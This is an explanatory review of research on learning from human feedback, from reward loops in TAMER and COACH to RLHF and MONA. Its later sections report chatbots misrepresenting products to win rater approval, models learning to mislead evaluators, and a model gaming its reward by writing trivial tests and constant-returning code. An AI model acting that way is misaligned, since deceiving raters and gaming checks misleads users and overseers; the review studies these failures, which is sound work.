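Knox and Stone recommend that, if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either be myopic or treat the task as continuing. They favour myopic agents for present applications because realistic tasks are usually too large for a planner that considers every state, but see farsighted agents in continuing tasks as the more promising direction for research. In their 2012 paper, they had suspected that fully myopic agents (γ = 0) would generally be best for common episodic tasks.

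The effect of γ in episodic tasks is well supported. It appears with fixed feedback and with live trainers, in two quite different tasks, and the mechanism predicts it. The exact values of γ are less certain, because the episodic maze had only 7 to 10 trainers at each γ, too few to show where between 0.7 and 0.99 agents start exploiting loops instead of finishing. That point must also depend on the length of the loop, the size of the rewards and how many steps the agent takes each second. Knox and Stone warn that a different interface, different instructions or different values for the two keys might change the results.

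Later work has extended these experiments more than it has repeated them. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, used a 30-square maze with a 19-move route to address the local planner's difficulty. Before training, a person steered the agent to the goal once. The program inferred a reward function from this demonstration and used it to initialize its model of the trainer, so the agent had some estimate of the value of distant squares before anyone gave it feedback. With γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99, agents that started this way needed less feedback to learn the best route.

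One of the researchers did all the training, in ten sessions per setting, and continued each session until the agent had learned the best route, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary trainers would fail at each γ. It does show that a surplus of praise isn't inevitable. Without a demonstration, only 18% to 25% of this trainer's feedback was positive, even at γ = 0, where all ten Mechanical Turk trainers had given mostly positive reward. Someone who knows how the agent learns may give different feedback from someone who has just watched a short video.

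The 2020 study of facial feedback by Li and colleagues had many more trainers. They were 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, who taught an agent to play a version of the video game Mario. The study used TAMER and treated feedback as immediate reward. The researchers told some trainers that the agent would also learn from their facial expressions, although it actually learned only from key presses. They also varied whether trainers competed with one another, but did not compare different values of γ.

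## Can feedback be read so that no loop arises?

Knox and Stone dealt with loops by making the agent short-sighted or by letting the task continue after the goal. In both cases the agent still collected key presses as reward. Other researchers kept the keys but changed how the learner interprets a press. A learner has a reason to loop only if it gains something from receiving the same praise again, so interpreting the praise differently can remove that gain at any discount factor.

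### A press as a label

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat a press as a label, "right" or "wrong", for the action the agent has just taken. They assume that the trainer knows the right action and that random errors leave each label correct with a fixed probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is right is

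C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula starts from even odds. With C = 0.8, each "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. A surplus of one "right" label gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. With C = 0.5, the labels are random, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are.

Suppose Fido's owner has praised the step from the far tile to the near tile fifty times and the step through the door once. On the far tile, Fido is almost certain that stepping forward is right. On the near tile, the one label makes him 80% sure that going through the door is right. The fifty labels from the far tile don't enter that calculation, so he has no reason to step back just to be praised for coming forward again. The formula has no discount factor.

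Bad labels can still send Fido back and forth. If his owner praises every step onto the path in either direction, as many of Ho's participants did, the labels give him no particular reason to go toward the door.

The agents in *Policy Shaping* also earned ordinary reward from a game, which they kept separate from the labels. They estimated how likely each action was to be best, once from game reward and once from the labels, and multiplied the two estimates. If game reward gives going in a 30% chance of being best and stepping back 70%, while the labels give 80% and 20%, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the agent goes in 63% of the time.

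Griffith and colleagues used a simulated trainer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger to compare an agent that read the trainer's presses as labels on its actions with agents that added the presses to the game reward. They measured how much of the possible improvement each gained over an agent that learned from game reward alone. In Frogger, with a correct label after every action, the label reader gained 45% and the agent that added the presses gained 11%. When the trainer labelled half the actions and got 80% of those right, the figures were 22% and 5%. In Pac-Man, the label reader did better with perfect labels, gaining 77% compared with 54%, but slightly worse with imperfect ones, gaining 13% compared with 17%.

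According to a footnote to these results, the agents that added up presses could end in infinite loops when the labels were rare or inconsistent. In Frogger this happened whenever a press was worth more than 1, so the researchers had to set its value to 1. In Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came close and chased it off. The trainer was a program that followed a sensible policy, so gaps and errors in the feedback were enough to cause the loops without any other quirks of human trainers.

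People's labels worked better than a simulated teacher's. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge recorded Pac-Man games, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The agent then learned over 1,000 games with C set to 0.7. On the harder board, it averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with the simulated teacher and 413 with the people's labels. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, whereas people accepted several ways to win.

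These labels came from videos, so the agent could not respond to its teachers, and the experiment doesn't show how people would label an agent that kept retracing its steps. It does show that the assumption about the trainer is reasonable, at least for a game in which people can see whether a move is good.

Cederborg and colleagues also explain why it is demanding for the teacher when the agent adds up her feedback as reward. To steer such an agent, she must give the same total for every route to the same outcome, so she has to remember all the reward she has given. If the agent instead reads her feedback as a label on a move, she only has to judge that move.

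### What silence tells the learner

In the simplest case, the loop arises because the trainer says nothing when Fido steps back, and an agent that adds up reward treats her silence as zero penalty. A learner that infers the reason for her silence interprets it differently.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), model a trainer who first judges the action, with a small probability ε of error, and then decides whether to respond. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she thinks the action right and μ⁻ if she thinks it wrong. The chance of silence is therefore

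- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one

The table gives these for three kinds of trainer, using parameter values from one of the researchers' simulations (ε = 0.05, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ set to 0.1 or 0.9).

| Trainer | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly praises | 14% | 86% |
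| Mostly punishes | 86% | 14% |

If Fido's owner mostly praises, silence after Fido steps back reduces the odds that the step was right to about a sixth of what they were. The feedback that made pacing rewarding for a dog trying to collect biscuits is now evidence that Fido should stop pacing. If his owner mostly punishes, the same silence is evidence that the step was fine.

Many people train mainly by praise. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies with volunteers. In 125 of 227 sessions, trainers responded to most right actions and stayed silent after most wrong ones. In 93 they responded to most actions of both kinds, and in 6 they mainly punished. The mix depends on who the trainers are. The volunteers included members of online dog-training communities, who tended to train by praise. Mechanical Turk workers who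 taught an agent drawn as a dog regularly responded to both right and wrong actions in 151 of 178 sessions and relied mainly on praise in 25.

A learner therefore can't fix the meaning of silence in advance. One version of the algorithm, I-SABL, infers it during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, the learner compares how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions there, and uses the result to interpret silence in other situations.

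The volunteers taught an on-screen dog to run toward rats that appeared at the edges of a field. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that assumed regular responses to everything. In an earlier comparison, that simpler version had reached 53%, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward. However, where the dog ran had no effect on what came next, so no loop was possible in this task.

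The researchers then tested learners with simulated trainers, who behaved as the model assumes, on a grid of 225 squares where a learner could have gone round in circles. When the trainer mostly praised, I-SABL identified the intended route after 69 steps on average, while a learner that ignored silence needed 153. A learner that assumed a mostly punishing trainer failed in most runs because it took silence after each mistake as approval.

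Human silence is hard to interpret. Cederborg's teachers gave no response to about 30% of the moves they watched, and the agent learned faster when it counted those moves as good. This held even when the experimenters had told teachers that silence would mean the agent could have done better. Part of the reason was that the recorded moves were better than random ones, so a learner that counted them all as good beat one that counted them all as bad.

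### Does the same action always earn the same feedback?

Methods that read feedback as labels assume that the trainer has a target in mind and judges each action against it, whatever the learner did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) tested this assumption. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50.

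The experimenters scripted three attempts. In the first two, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third attempt, every dog took the detour, and the experimenters compared the ratings of the first step of the detour.

| Dog's first two attempts | Average rating of the first step of the detour |
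|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Ratings given after the dog had behaved badly differed significantly from those in the other two conditions, which didn't differ from each other. People who had watched the dog trample the green mildly praised a step, while people who had seen it do as well or better scolded it for the same step.

The experimenters may have strengthened the effect by telling participants beforehand whether their dog was bad, alright or good and showing them examples, which invited comparison with its record. Ratings after a bad dog also varied widely (a standard deviation of 22.2 around an average of 9.8), so some people scolded the detour anyway. Still, a learner that treats every press as a fixed fact about the step would have to reconcile praise and scolding for the same move.

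### COACH and the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might choose. The COACH algorithm needs no record of rewards and no estimate of value, because it assumes that the trainer's feedback is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

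Its update comes from a standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient theorem. Suppose a set of adjustable numbers θ determines the probability π(s, a) of each action. The direction in which to change θ so that the expected return ρ rises fastest is

∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. The weight d(s) reflects how often and how soon the agent visits state s, and ∇π is how an action's probability changes with θ.

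Three steps lead from here to COACH. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so any changes in them add up to 0. Subtracting the same number from every Q in a state therefore leaves the sum as it was, and if that number is V(s), the advantage takes Q's place. Next, the agent tries one action at a time instead of summing over all of them, and it tries its favourite actions more often, so it divides each update by π(s, a) to compensate. Finally, the trainer's feedback f stands in for the advantage:

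change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate. Praise makes the action more likely, a scolding makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

For real-time use, COACH has to match each press to the right action. It applies the press to the agent's action a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of recent updates that fades by a factor λ at each step. A press then has its full effect on the action it was meant for, λ times that effect on the action before, λ² times on the one before that, and so on.

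The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller with buttons worth +1, +4 and −1. COACH applied each press to what the robot was doing six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a pink ball and backing away from it.

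Two of the behaviours required the trainer to combine lessons. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4 to reinforce the whole approach. TAMER, which takes whichever action it predicts the trainer will reward most, learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of these. It also forgot a behaviour it had learned. After many rapid presses for staying still, a single later press for staying still lowered TAMER's estimate of how much the trainer liked it, and the robot drove off. COACH, by contrast, becomes more likely to repeat an action after any praise.

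The demonstration had one trainer, who was also one of the researchers and deliberately cut back praise for whatever the robot had already learned. It shows that COACH works when the feedback behaves like an advantage, but not that other people's feedback behaves that way.

### Why a true advantage can't support a loop

Fido is on his two tiles, his only reward is 5 for going in, and γ = 0.9. He always steps forward from the far tile, but on the near tile he is equally likely to go in or step back. The value of the near tile is then 4.20, going in is worth 5, and stepping back is worth 3.40. A trainer who gave the exact advantage would give +0.80 for going in, −0.80 for stepping back, and 0 for stepping forward from the far tile, since Fido always does that, so he would lose 0.80 each time he stepped back and then forward again.

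The reason is general. When each action has a predictable result, the advantage equals

A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the task's own reward and s′ is the next state. The last two terms are a potential-based reward, of the kind that leaves the best policy unchanged, with each state's value as its score. So a loop of n steps that starts and ends in state s brings the reward that the task itself gives for the loop, minus (1 − γⁿ)V(s). If the task pays nothing for going round and V(s) is positive, the loop always has a negative total. An agent could even add these numbers up, with a farsighted γ, and still prefer the door.

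The advantage also averages zero under the current policy. In the example, Fido chooses each action on the near tile half the time, so the average advantage there is 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0. As he becomes more likely to go in, the value of the near tile rises toward 5 and the praise for going in shrinks toward 0. Once he always goes in, he gets 0 for going in and would get −0.95 for stepping back.

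*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* uses this property in a proof. The trace in COACH credits each action with feedback on later actions too. If the feedback is the true advantage, this doesn't bring back the incentive to set up future praise, because the later feedback averages zero whatever the earlier action was. It adds noise to the update but doesn't favour one action over another.

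### When the praise shrinks but doesn't stop

After seven days of perfect walks, Ho's participants still gave the dog about 0.43 for a correct step. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would have given 0, because a step that the dog always takes has no advantage. Other work on COACH describes people's praise as fading as the learner settles into correct behaviour. Both can be true, since praise can fade without reaching zero.

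What COACH does with the leftover praise depends on the trace. An action k steps before a press gets credit of λᵏ times its value, so over time each action collects

f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …

This is the formula for the return, with λ in place of γ. If Fido gets 0.43 for each step forward and nothing for a step back, and keeps pacing, the step back is credited with 0.43λ/(1 − λ²). At λ = 0.95 that is about 4.2, compared with at most 1 for entering the house on the scale Ho's participants used. Pacing scores higher for any λ above about 0.81. With λ = 0, each action is credited only with its own feedback, so the step back earns nothing, as with γ = 0.

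The TurtleBot used λ = 0.95 for ordinary presses. At 30 decisions a second, an action one second before a press received only about a fifth of the press's value, so these presses could have reinforced only a very quick loop. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, so an action a minute before a press still received 83% of the press's value. A trainer who used that button freely for partial progress could create the loops that COACH seems to avoid.

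A related problem, according to the convergence paper, is that the original COACH omits the discount factor, so it behaves as if γ were 1 even in a task where the future should count for less. The paper's replacement, E-COACH, multiplies each press by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. The paper proves that E-COACH learns well from three kinds of feedback: the task's own reward, the true advantage, and labels of 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one.

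The proof for labels applies only to tasks that never end, because it takes the highest possible total to be 1 + γ + γ² + …, which an agent can't collect in a task that ends. In an episode that ends at the door, a farsighted Fido still collects more by pacing than by going in. E-COACH adds the labels up, so in an episodic task it has the same weakness as any other agent that collects praise. The label formula from *Policy Shaping* avoids this because it never adds labels from different states.

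### Reusing old feedback

People give little feedback, so programs with large neural networks store it and learn from each button press many times. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues adapted COACH in this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019). They trained agents in Minecraft from the raw screen image, with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

Their program stores short stretches of play, each ending when the trainer pressed a key, and samples from them at random for training. Because the policy has changed by then, the program multiplies each stored action's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the agent took it. If Fido had a 50% chance of going in when his owner praised him and now has a 95% chance, the ratio is 1.9.

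The ratio corrects for how often the agent takes the action, but it doesn't update the praise. When Fido's owner praised him, the praise meant that going in was better than what he usually did at the time. Now that he nearly always goes in, the advantage is close to 0, yet the program replays the original praise with almost twice the weight. The old feedback also no longer averages zero. In the earlier example, it averages 0.72 on the near tile under the new policy (0.95 × 0.80 − 0.05 × 0.80), so the trace credits whatever action brought Fido to that tile. If he stepped back, stepped forward and heard praise in a stored sequence, the program will keep rewarding the step back each time it samples that sequence.

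Labels stay useful for longer, because a label from the first minute is as good as one from the last if the trainer's idea of the right action stays the same. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, relies on this. Its method trains a neural network to estimate whether each action is right and combines it with any algorithm that learns from stored experience. In simulation, the method matched or beat the alternatives on average. It is still hard to choose between the two readings, because the user study suggests that people's button presses do go out of date.

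### Turning advice into potential-based reward

If trainers won't give feedback in the form that rules out loops, a program could try to convert it. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to do so in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). The learner keeps a second set of estimates, Φ(s, a), and trains them on the negative of the trainer's feedback:

Φ(s, a) = −f + γΦ(s′, a′)

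Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = f. Once the estimates settle, the trainer's feedback is a discounted change in score, which is the form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose the owner praises steps forward and ignores steps back, and Fido keeps pacing back and forth until the estimates settle. If the end state has a score of 0, entering it then brings the large final reward that the owner never thought to give, which makes up for the praise Fido loses by leaving.

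Converting a trainer's feedback into potential-based reward has two drawbacks. Behboudian and colleagues, who proposed phasing out a trainer's bonuses, found a flaw in the argument that the method preserves the best policy. The more basic drawback is that potential-based reward is designed not to affect which policy is best, so the agent needs some other reward to define the task. A game's score can do this, but when a person's key presses are all the agent has, converting them removes its only information about the goal. Recent papers on potential-based reward, such as the 2025 and 2026 ones on action-dependent and dynamic shaping, deal with bonuses that a program computes in settings with a separate task reward.

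### Comparing clips of behaviour

A trainer can also watch two short clips and say which she prefers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and it became the model for much later work. The program fits a reward function to the choices and then trains an agent to maximise that reward. To fit it, the program assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the larger total reward:

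P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of reward in the two clips.

Suppose Fido's owner cares only that he goes inside. In one clip, a dog three steps from the door walks two steps toward it. In the other, a dog next to the door walks two steps away. Neither dog goes inside, so both clips have a total reward of 0, and the formula predicts that she is equally likely to choose either. But any owner would choose the first clip, because she can see where each dog is heading.

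The program can account for the owner's choice only by assigning reward to the steps. It could assign 1 to each step forward and 0 to each step back, or 0.5 and −0.5. Both pairs give a difference of 2 between the clips and predict her choice with 88% probability, so this comparison can't distinguish them. With the first pair, an agent that looks far ahead will pace back and forth. The owner's forecast has become a reward for progress, although she never pressed a key for any individual step.

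*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people choose the clip with less regret. The regret of a step is how much return it gives up compared with the best available action, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. If going in earns a reward of 5 and γ = 0.9, the clip of the dog walking toward the door has zero regret. The dog that walks away gives up 0.95 on its first step and about 0.86 on its second, for a total of 1.8. With that total, the same formula predicts that the owner prefers the first clip 86% of the time, even though no step short of the door is rewarded.

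Unlike the advantage in COACH, regret doesn't depend on what the learner usually does, because it is always measured against the best policy. The best action has zero regret and every other action has positive regret, so if an agent received the negative of regret as its reward, no loop could have a positive total.

The researchers collected people's choices between clips and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Reward functions fitted on the regret assumption also led to policies that better matched people's preferences. The researchers also proved that a program given unlimited choices based on regret can recover a reward function equivalent to the person's own, a guarantee that the summed-reward assumption lacks in several settings. This is the most direct evidence that people judge behaviour by where it leads, because it compares two readings of the same choices.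 The better fit doesn't establish that anyone calculates regret.

Regret is harder to use because calculating how much a step gives up requires knowing the best policy, which depends on the reward function the program is still trying to learn. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna et al., 2023) avoids this circularity by training the policy without a reward function. It treats the probability the policy gives an action as a measure of that action's advantage, and adjusts the policy to give higher probability to the actions in preferred clips. The agent therefore has no reward to accumulate by repeating a loop.

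By 2025 the same group was asking whether people could adapt to the model instead. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which experimenters showed people the quantities behind a preference model such as regret, taught them to choose by it, or reworded the question. Each change moved people's choices significantly closer to the intended model. Knox and Stone had doubted that instruction would be enough to prevent loops in key-press feedback, where a trainer has to balance her praise over every possible route. That is much harder than choosing between two clips by a stated standard.

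## Do raters of language models reward the outcome or their forecast of it?

The method that Christiano and colleagues tried on short clips of behaviour became the usual way to tune language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A program fits a reward model to many such choices, as with the clips, but each answer gets a single reward instead of a sum over steps. Training then makes the language model more likely to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

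Developers typically ask raters how helpful or harmless an answer is. As Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS*, these qualities depend on what people do after reading the answer and what happens to them as a result. The rater usually judges the answer before anyone has acted on it, so her approval is based on a forecast, like the biscuits that Fido gets on the path.

### One judgement for a whole answer

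The parallel with Fido is only partial, because standard RLHF treats the whole answer as one action, rewards it once, and ends the episode. The model can't return to an earlier state to collect another reward. The return is a single term, G = r₁, for any discount factor γ from 0 to 1, so discounting can neither cause nor prevent a positive reward cycle.

With language models, the harm comes from raters forecasting wrongly. Fido's owner forecasts correctly, since each step she praises does bring him closer to the door, and the trouble starts when Fido adds up her praise. A rater's forecast can be wrong because of the answer itself. Fido can't mislead his owner about how close he is to the door, but a chatbot can describe a television as better than it is, and a rater who believes the description will approve.

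### Judging advice before and after its consequences

Liang and colleagues compare two ways to value an answer. Both start from the person's utility, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow once she acts on the answer:

- The foresight value is the utility she expects, given what she believes after reading the answer.
- The hindsight value is the utility that a simulator expects, given what it predicts about the world.

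A model can raise the foresight value by making the rater more optimistic. If the designer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input, the model's answer doesn't affect the simulator's picture of the world. That picture may still be wrong, but the model can't raise its reward by distorting it.

They also work out how much of the future a judge needs to see. If she compares two policies by their first N steps of consequences, her comparison differs from the full one by at most

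γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when the rater sees no consequences, as in ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 3.1 if she sees 10 steps and 0.05 if she sees 50. The result assumes that what she sees is accurate, so it doesn't cover errors in a simulation.

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with a chatbot. Each customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose among three options. The chatbot had a list of eight features for each option, some marked as unspecified, and the customer had to ask it about them. The customer then bought one option or none. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying an option without the required feature had a utility of −1. Otherwise the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by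 the price paid.

In one example, two 8K televisions cost $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, with no stated resolution, cost $1,010. Buying the $1,438 set had a utility of 1 and buying the $1,860 set 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate judgements recommended the $1,010 set as the cheapest 8K option, and the customer bought it.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, replaced human participants entirely in the training. It played the customer, simulated the consequences, and chose which of two shops had given better service. In the RLHF version it chose without knowing whether the product had met the customer's requirement, while in the hindsight version it was told this first. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller chatbots.

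The researchers trained chatbots with two algorithms. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the chatbot writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chatbot learns directly from the stored comparisons, without a reward model. The table shows results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
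|---|---|---|
| DPO, judged before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, judged after the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, judged before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, judged after the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, judged after the outcome, with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Yet customer satisfaction was close to the maximum. During training on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while utility fell. Similarly, predicted reward rose while performance collapsed in Knox and Stone's farsighted car.

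The weaker simulator in the last row was the chatbot's own base model, Llama-2-7B, which predicted consequences less accurately. Using it lowered utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports the claim that a simulator can be useful without being very accurate. The gap between satisfaction and utility was significantly larger with PPO than with DPO, possibly because PPO lets the chatbot try new exaggerations and learn which ones score well.

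The pattern also appeared when the chatbot recommended restaurants and online courses, and it carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the original Llama-3-8B scored an average of 0.44 for avoiding made-up content, compared with 0.43 after RLHF on the shopping task and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### What shoppers thought later

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 participants online and gave each a product to look for and a required feature. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate judgements, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, and the chatbot gave pre-generated answers. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether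 to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

| Average per participant | Immediate judgements | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings of the two chatbots barely differ, so a shop could not have used them to tell which chatbot was better. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate judgements lowered their rating by more than a point after learning how their purchase had turned out, which is direct evidence that an immediate rating contains a forecast. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47), but first ratings of the other chatbot did (p = 0.0005).

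The study tested how people react to the trained chatbots, but a language model gave the feedback that trained them. To check whether its feedback resembled people's, the researchers showed 10 of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The majority preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten, and the language model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are a small sample, and a majority can hide a lot of disagreement between raters.

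Exaggeration was also unusually likely to succeed in the shop, because the chatbot was the customer's only source of information about the products and the customer could not detect a false claim before buying. A rater who can look up a specification would make better forecasts. But raters of medical or legal advice are often closer to the customer's position, since the consequences may take months to appear.

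### More approval without more accuracy

A few months earlier, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had asked whether raters can still tell correct answers from incorrect ones after a model is trained with RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 raters, all experienced readers, had three minutes, which is too short for most people to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

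The reading task used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of the same kind of answer and one fitted to general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, the researchers had noticed that people relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest, out of an average of 34. This reward is plainly a forecast, because it uses success on two easy tests to predict success on the rest.

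| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, raters did worse than chance at choosing between the two options. They took 558 seconds per program instead of 540 and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a rater wrote.

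Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that much of the result may come from major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question whether this study shows models learning to do so under ordinary conditions. Until someone reruns the other experiments, the table is weak evidence that models do.

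*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general pattern by comparing what a model asserts with what it believes. Before RLHF, the model made positive claims about a feature in 20.9% of cases where the truth was unknown and in 11.8% of cases where it was negative. After RLHF, it made more positive claims, especially when its confidence was low. An index of indifference to truth, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.25. If training rewards the rater's hopes, one would expect the model's assertions to stop depending on the facts.

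### Training on the forecast alone

An agent that acts over many steps can make its result look good when someone checks it, so the outcome might be misleading. To address this, *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, proposed training such an agent on forecasts, without using the results to reward the steps that led to them.

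A MONA agent chooses the action with the highest value of

rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer, who may be a person or a program, gives this approval without seeing what the agent does next. Later rewards don't count toward the action.

This returns to TAMER's γ = 0, which protects against loops and assumes that the person's feedback already accounts for the future. Farquhar and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's 2012 paper among earlier work on myopic learning from human feedback. They note that this earlier work did not focus on reward hacking, by which they mean getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer would not want.

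The short horizon and the forecast depend on each other. Suppose the prize for going in is 5 and Fido's owner correctly forecasts his discounted return at γ = 0.9. On the near tile, she gives 5 for going in and 4.05 for stepping back, and on the far tile she gives 4.5 for stepping forward. If Fido considers only her next response, he goes in. If he adds up her responses at γ = 0.99, he would collect about 427 by pacing between the two tiles, because each forecast already includes the prize and he would count it again at every step.

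Rewarding forecasts need not hurt the agent's performance if the forecasts are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If the expert is the best possible, so is the agent.

### Tests that were too easy

In Farquhar and colleagues' main demonstration, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem in one turn and the program in the next. A second copy of the model, which didn't change during training, scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the program's.

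The model can earn more reward by writing trivial tests. If it writes ten varied tests and then a 250-character program that passes eight of them, it earns 0.1 for the tests and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the program, a total of 0.4. If it writes the same trivial test ten times, the tests are still correct and earn 0.1, but a 50-character program can pass them all and earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, for a total of 1.0. Ordinary training credits the whole total to the choice of tests. MONA credits only the 0.1, which is the same either way, so the model gains nothing from trivial tests.

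The researchers trained ten models with each method on 649 problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. Both methods gave the same reward for each turn and differed only in whether the program's score counted toward the tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of model wrote better programs. By about step 500, models trained with the ordinary method typically repeated a single trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016. Later in training, these models' programs returned a constant.

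The models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on independent tests, and they kept improving throughout training. They had also tried the trivial tests, so the difference lay in what training reinforced. The "overseer" was a program that judged only whether tests were correct, which Farquhar and colleagues see as a sign that a crude forecast can be enough. The models therefore got no reward for varied tests, and they may have kept writing them because they already did so before training.

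The starting point was also artificial. Gemini already wrote good programs, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected learning in subtle ways.

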